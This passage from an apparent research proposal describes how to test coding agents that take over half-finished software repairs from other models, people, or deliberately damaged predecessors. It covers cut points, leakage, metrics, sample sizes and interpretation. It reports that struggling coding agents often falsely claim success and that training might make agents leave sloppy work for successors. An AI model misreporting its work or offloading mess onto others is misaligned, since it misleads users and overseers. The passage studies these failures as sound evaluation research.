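The test issues would come from projects that none of the agents had trained on. The agents would take over from the models used in mixed practice, a model from a new family, people, and predecessors whose work the researchers had deliberately damaged.

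To produce unfinished human work for the tests, developers could spend an hour on each issue while software saved their files and commands. Abandoned fixes from public projects would be more realistic, but some were abandoned because nobody could finish them. *SWE-Residual* (Li et al.) lists the lack of human work as a gap in its tests, which used states left by models from three families.

To make damaged work, researchers would take a sound but unfinished repair and introduce one fault, such as a reversed condition, so they would know exactly what the successor should find. They would also test the successor on the original version to see whether it reports faults that aren't there. Artificial faults may differ from real ones, so the test also needs unfinished work that nobody altered.

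### Tasks that finish too early

If researchers interrupt every predecessor after the same number of steps, many easy tasks will already be finished. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard coding tasks, and an agent working alone solves 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Suppose also that the predecessor finishes 80 easy tasks and 10 hard ones before the handoff. The same agent would solve only 39% of the remaining 110 tasks, even if it started from the original code. Comparing its success rate on takeovers with 55% would therefore make handoffs look harmful even if they had no effect.

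In Ganz and colleagues' results, for example, Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the issues that Haiku was still working on at the switch, but 54.6% of those that Opus was still working on. To allow for this difference, they compared each handoff with the models' solo results on the same issues.

In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the predecessor's complete run and then cut it at fixed percentages of its length, so every task yielded a handoff, even when the predecessor finished quickly. The position of the cut matters. GLM-5.3 solved 51.3% of tasks when it continued Qwen's full history from the 30% point and 38.9% from the 75% point. The proposed experiment would cut every predecessor's run at 25%, 50% and 75%, and compare agents only when they start from identical states.

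### Recoverable starts without the answer

A coding agent can usually discard inherited edits and start again, so almost any state is recoverable in that sense. It is more useful to check whether anyone can finish the repair from the inherited files.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) checked whether a fix was still possible in 129 states that followed errors by agents using customer-service, personal and other apps. In 57 states, a sequence of permitted actions corrected the error in a restored copy. In 15, the environment's own code ruled out a fix. The remaining 57 were left as unknown. For a software repair, an engineer could combine the project's real fix with the inherited edits and run the hidden tests. Passing the tests would show that a solution exists, but not that the successor has enough information to find it.

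Several agents from outside the experiment should also attempt each state. In one set of simulated robot tasks in *RoboRecover* (2026), policies recovered from 15–20% of the situations their own actions had caused, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70%. The alternatives were chosen after the results were known, which inflates their recovery rates, but the gap is too large to treat one agent's failure as proof that a state is unsolvable. States that no agent solves should stay in the test as a separate group, because removing them would leave mostly easy ones.

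A prefix can also make success too easy, because late in a good run the files may already contain the whole repair. Researchers should therefore run the hidden tests at the moment of handoff and separately analyse the cases where the repair was already complete. These tests also give a baseline for the successor, which is the score it would get by changing nothing.

Information from after the cut must not reach the successor either. Li and colleagues rebuilt the code states in *SWE-Residual* from the predecessor's changes, left out its commit history, and stored the hidden tests elsewhere. Any handoff notes should come only from events before the cut. *RIPPLE* (2026) applies this rule to training labels, which a model writes without seeing later actions, the final repair or the test result.

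When a test concerns an earlier commitment, a model can sometimes work out the answer from the request alone. Li and colleagues screened their artificial half-finished tasks for this by checking whether a model could succeed with only the final request, with only the user's messages, and with the full history. Only 739 of 1,130 candidate tasks passed.

### What to measure

The main measure would be the share of unfinished repairs that pass the hidden tests after an agent takes them over. Each agent would also attempt the same issues starting from the original code, to show how well it performs without a handoff.

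A successor agent can finish a task without fixing the error it inherited. In the personal-app tasks that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B with repair guidance corrected 26% of the errors but completed none of the recoveries. Researchers should therefore record separately whether the successor fixed the known error and whether it finished the task.

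To measure damage, researchers would count tests that passed at the handoff but failed at the end, and finished repairs that the successor broke. To measure commitments, they would check whether the successor kept decisions in the history that software can verify, such as a user's instruction to keep a function's name. They should report both the average share of commitments kept and the share of takeovers in which the successor kept them all. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met 94.5% of Li and colleagues' criteria on average, but all of them in under 60% of tasks.

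A successor should also tell the user about faults it inherits. Dokme and colleagues accepted reports made before or after the correction, but did not count a recovery as complete if the agent made a false claim. This measure matters because coding agents that cannot recover commonly "manufacture success", according to *Failure as a Process* (2026). People should check a sample of the reports, including those on the sound twins, where any reported fault is a false alarm.

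The test would compare the cost of each takeover with the cost of the same agent's run from the original code, which also serves as the restart baseline. The comparison can leave out the predecessor's cost because it is the same whatever the successor does. Handoffs can have a good success rate but save little. In *AgentBaton*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.8% of tasks after taking over from Qwen at the 30% point and 68.1% alone, but the handoff cut the cost by only 6.1%.

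### Whether the successor knows whose work it is

Each agent would attempt every inherited state twice, in separate copies. In one copy, the instructions would say only that the task is unfinished. In the other, they would also say that another model or a person did the earlier work. Everything else would stay the same, including any warning to check the history.

If the added sentence helps the self-practice agent but not the mixed-practice agent, the self-practice agent probably treats unlabelled work as its own. A model may recognise without being told that it didn't write a text, which would shrink the difference between the two agents. Researchers could check for this without affecting the test by showing the history to a third copy of the agent and asking who wrote it.

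### How many takeovers

KC and Budathoki's Qwen completed about 24% of unfinished repairs from the files alone, which gives a plausible starting rate. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 34%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent takeovers needed for each agent is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.24 and p₂ is 0.34. The result is 7.85 × (0.182 + 0.224)/0.01, or about 320.

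Takeovers from the same task are not independent, because a hard issue tends to be hard from every cut. If each task supplies m takeovers whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each run were cut at three points and a fifth of the cuts failed the checks, 2.4 would remain per task, the same average as in KC and Budathoki's study. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.7, so each agent needs about 545 takeovers from about 227 tasks. Donner and Klar's textbook *Design and Analysis of Cluster Randomization Trials in Health Research* (2000) gives both formulas.

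The correlation is a guess, which a pilot study should replace with an estimate. The requirement would be about 410 takeovers if the correlation were 0.2 and about 680 if it were 0.8. More cuts per task would help little, because with a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of takeovers from one task gives no more information than two independent takeovers.

Each trained copy needs 545 takeovers from each kind of predecessor. With four kinds of predecessor and three trained copies of each of the three agents, one round of the test requires about 19,600 takeovers. Repeating it with the added sentence doubles that to about 39,200, still fewer than the 58,000 runs that Ganz and colleagues made. A matched analysis would probably need fewer takeovers, because all the agents face identical states.

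Small losses in ordinary performance are much harder to detect. Detecting a drop from 60% to 57% would take about 4,200 independent runs per agent by the same formula. The experiment could detect a large loss, but finding no significant difference would not rule out a loss of a few points.

### How to read the results

The most informative comparison is between the mixed-practice and self-practice agents when they take over from unfamiliar predecessors, and researchers should name it as the main comparison before they start. The table shows how to interpret the mixed-practice agent's results relative to the ordinary-start agent's.

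| Interpretation | Familiar predecessors, new tasks | Unfamiliar predecessors | Finished repairs | Ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General recovery | Better | Better after all three kinds | No more broken | About the same |
| Familiarity with certain predecessors | Better | About the same | No more broken | About the same |
| Better coding in general | Better | Better | No more broken | Better by a similar amount |
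| Distrust of all inherited work | Better on faulty work | Better on faulty work | More broken | About the same |
| Harm to ordinary performance | Any result | Any result | Any result | Worse |

If the self-practice agent does equally well when taking over from unfamiliar predecessors, developers don't need to collect other models' runs. If training helps the agent take over from the new model family but not from people, that would suggest it had learned habits common to language models. If training helps only on the damaged states, the result would be less useful, since real predecessors may make different mistakes.

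More than one row can apply. An agent could recover better from every kind of predecessor and still do worse on ordinary tasks. Whether to use the trained agent would then depend on how often its work begins with a handoff. If training raises the success rate by 10 points on inherited tasks and lowers it by 2 points on ordinary ones, overall success improves only if more than one task in six is inherited.

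### Whether practice makes agents careless

An agent that gets used to repairing bad work might take less care over the state it leaves. The proposed training does not directly reward such carelessness. Other models' runs are fixed recordings, and when the self-practice agent fails a task, that attempt gets no reward even if a later one repairs the damage.

The risk would be greater if developers trained both agents together and rewarded them only for the final result, because the predecessor would earn the same reward whether it worked tidily or left a mess that its successor cleaned up. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) describes a method that could reduce this risk by using the outcomes of later collaborators' decisions to train the agents that act earlier.

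An agent could still become careless without being directly rewarded for it, because habits can spread from one situation to another, as Setlur and colleagues found with a model's choice of theorem. An agent that has learned to fix faults late might similarly stop testing its work in the early stages.

To measure this, researchers would interrupt the three trained agents during ordinary runs on the same issues and give their unfinished work to one fixed successor that had no part in the training. If the successor solves fewer issues when taking over from the mixed-practice agent than from the ordinary-start agent, or needs more work to solve them, mixed practice has made the agent a worse predecessor.

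KC and Budathoki propose measuring how well an agent leaves its work by the effort its successor needs, but effort alone may be too crude a measure. Given only the files, Devstral needed a median of 175 events when it took over from Qwen, 179 from Gemma and 173 from another Devstral run, although the three had worked very differently. Researchers should therefore also count the working tests each agent had broken by the time it was cut off, the stray files it had left, and the false statements in its notes.

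Researchers should repeat these runs after telling the agents that someone else will finish the task. If the mixed-practice agent leaves worse work only when it expects a successor, it is relying on the successor to fix its work. If its work is worse in both cases, the training has weakened its ordinary habits.
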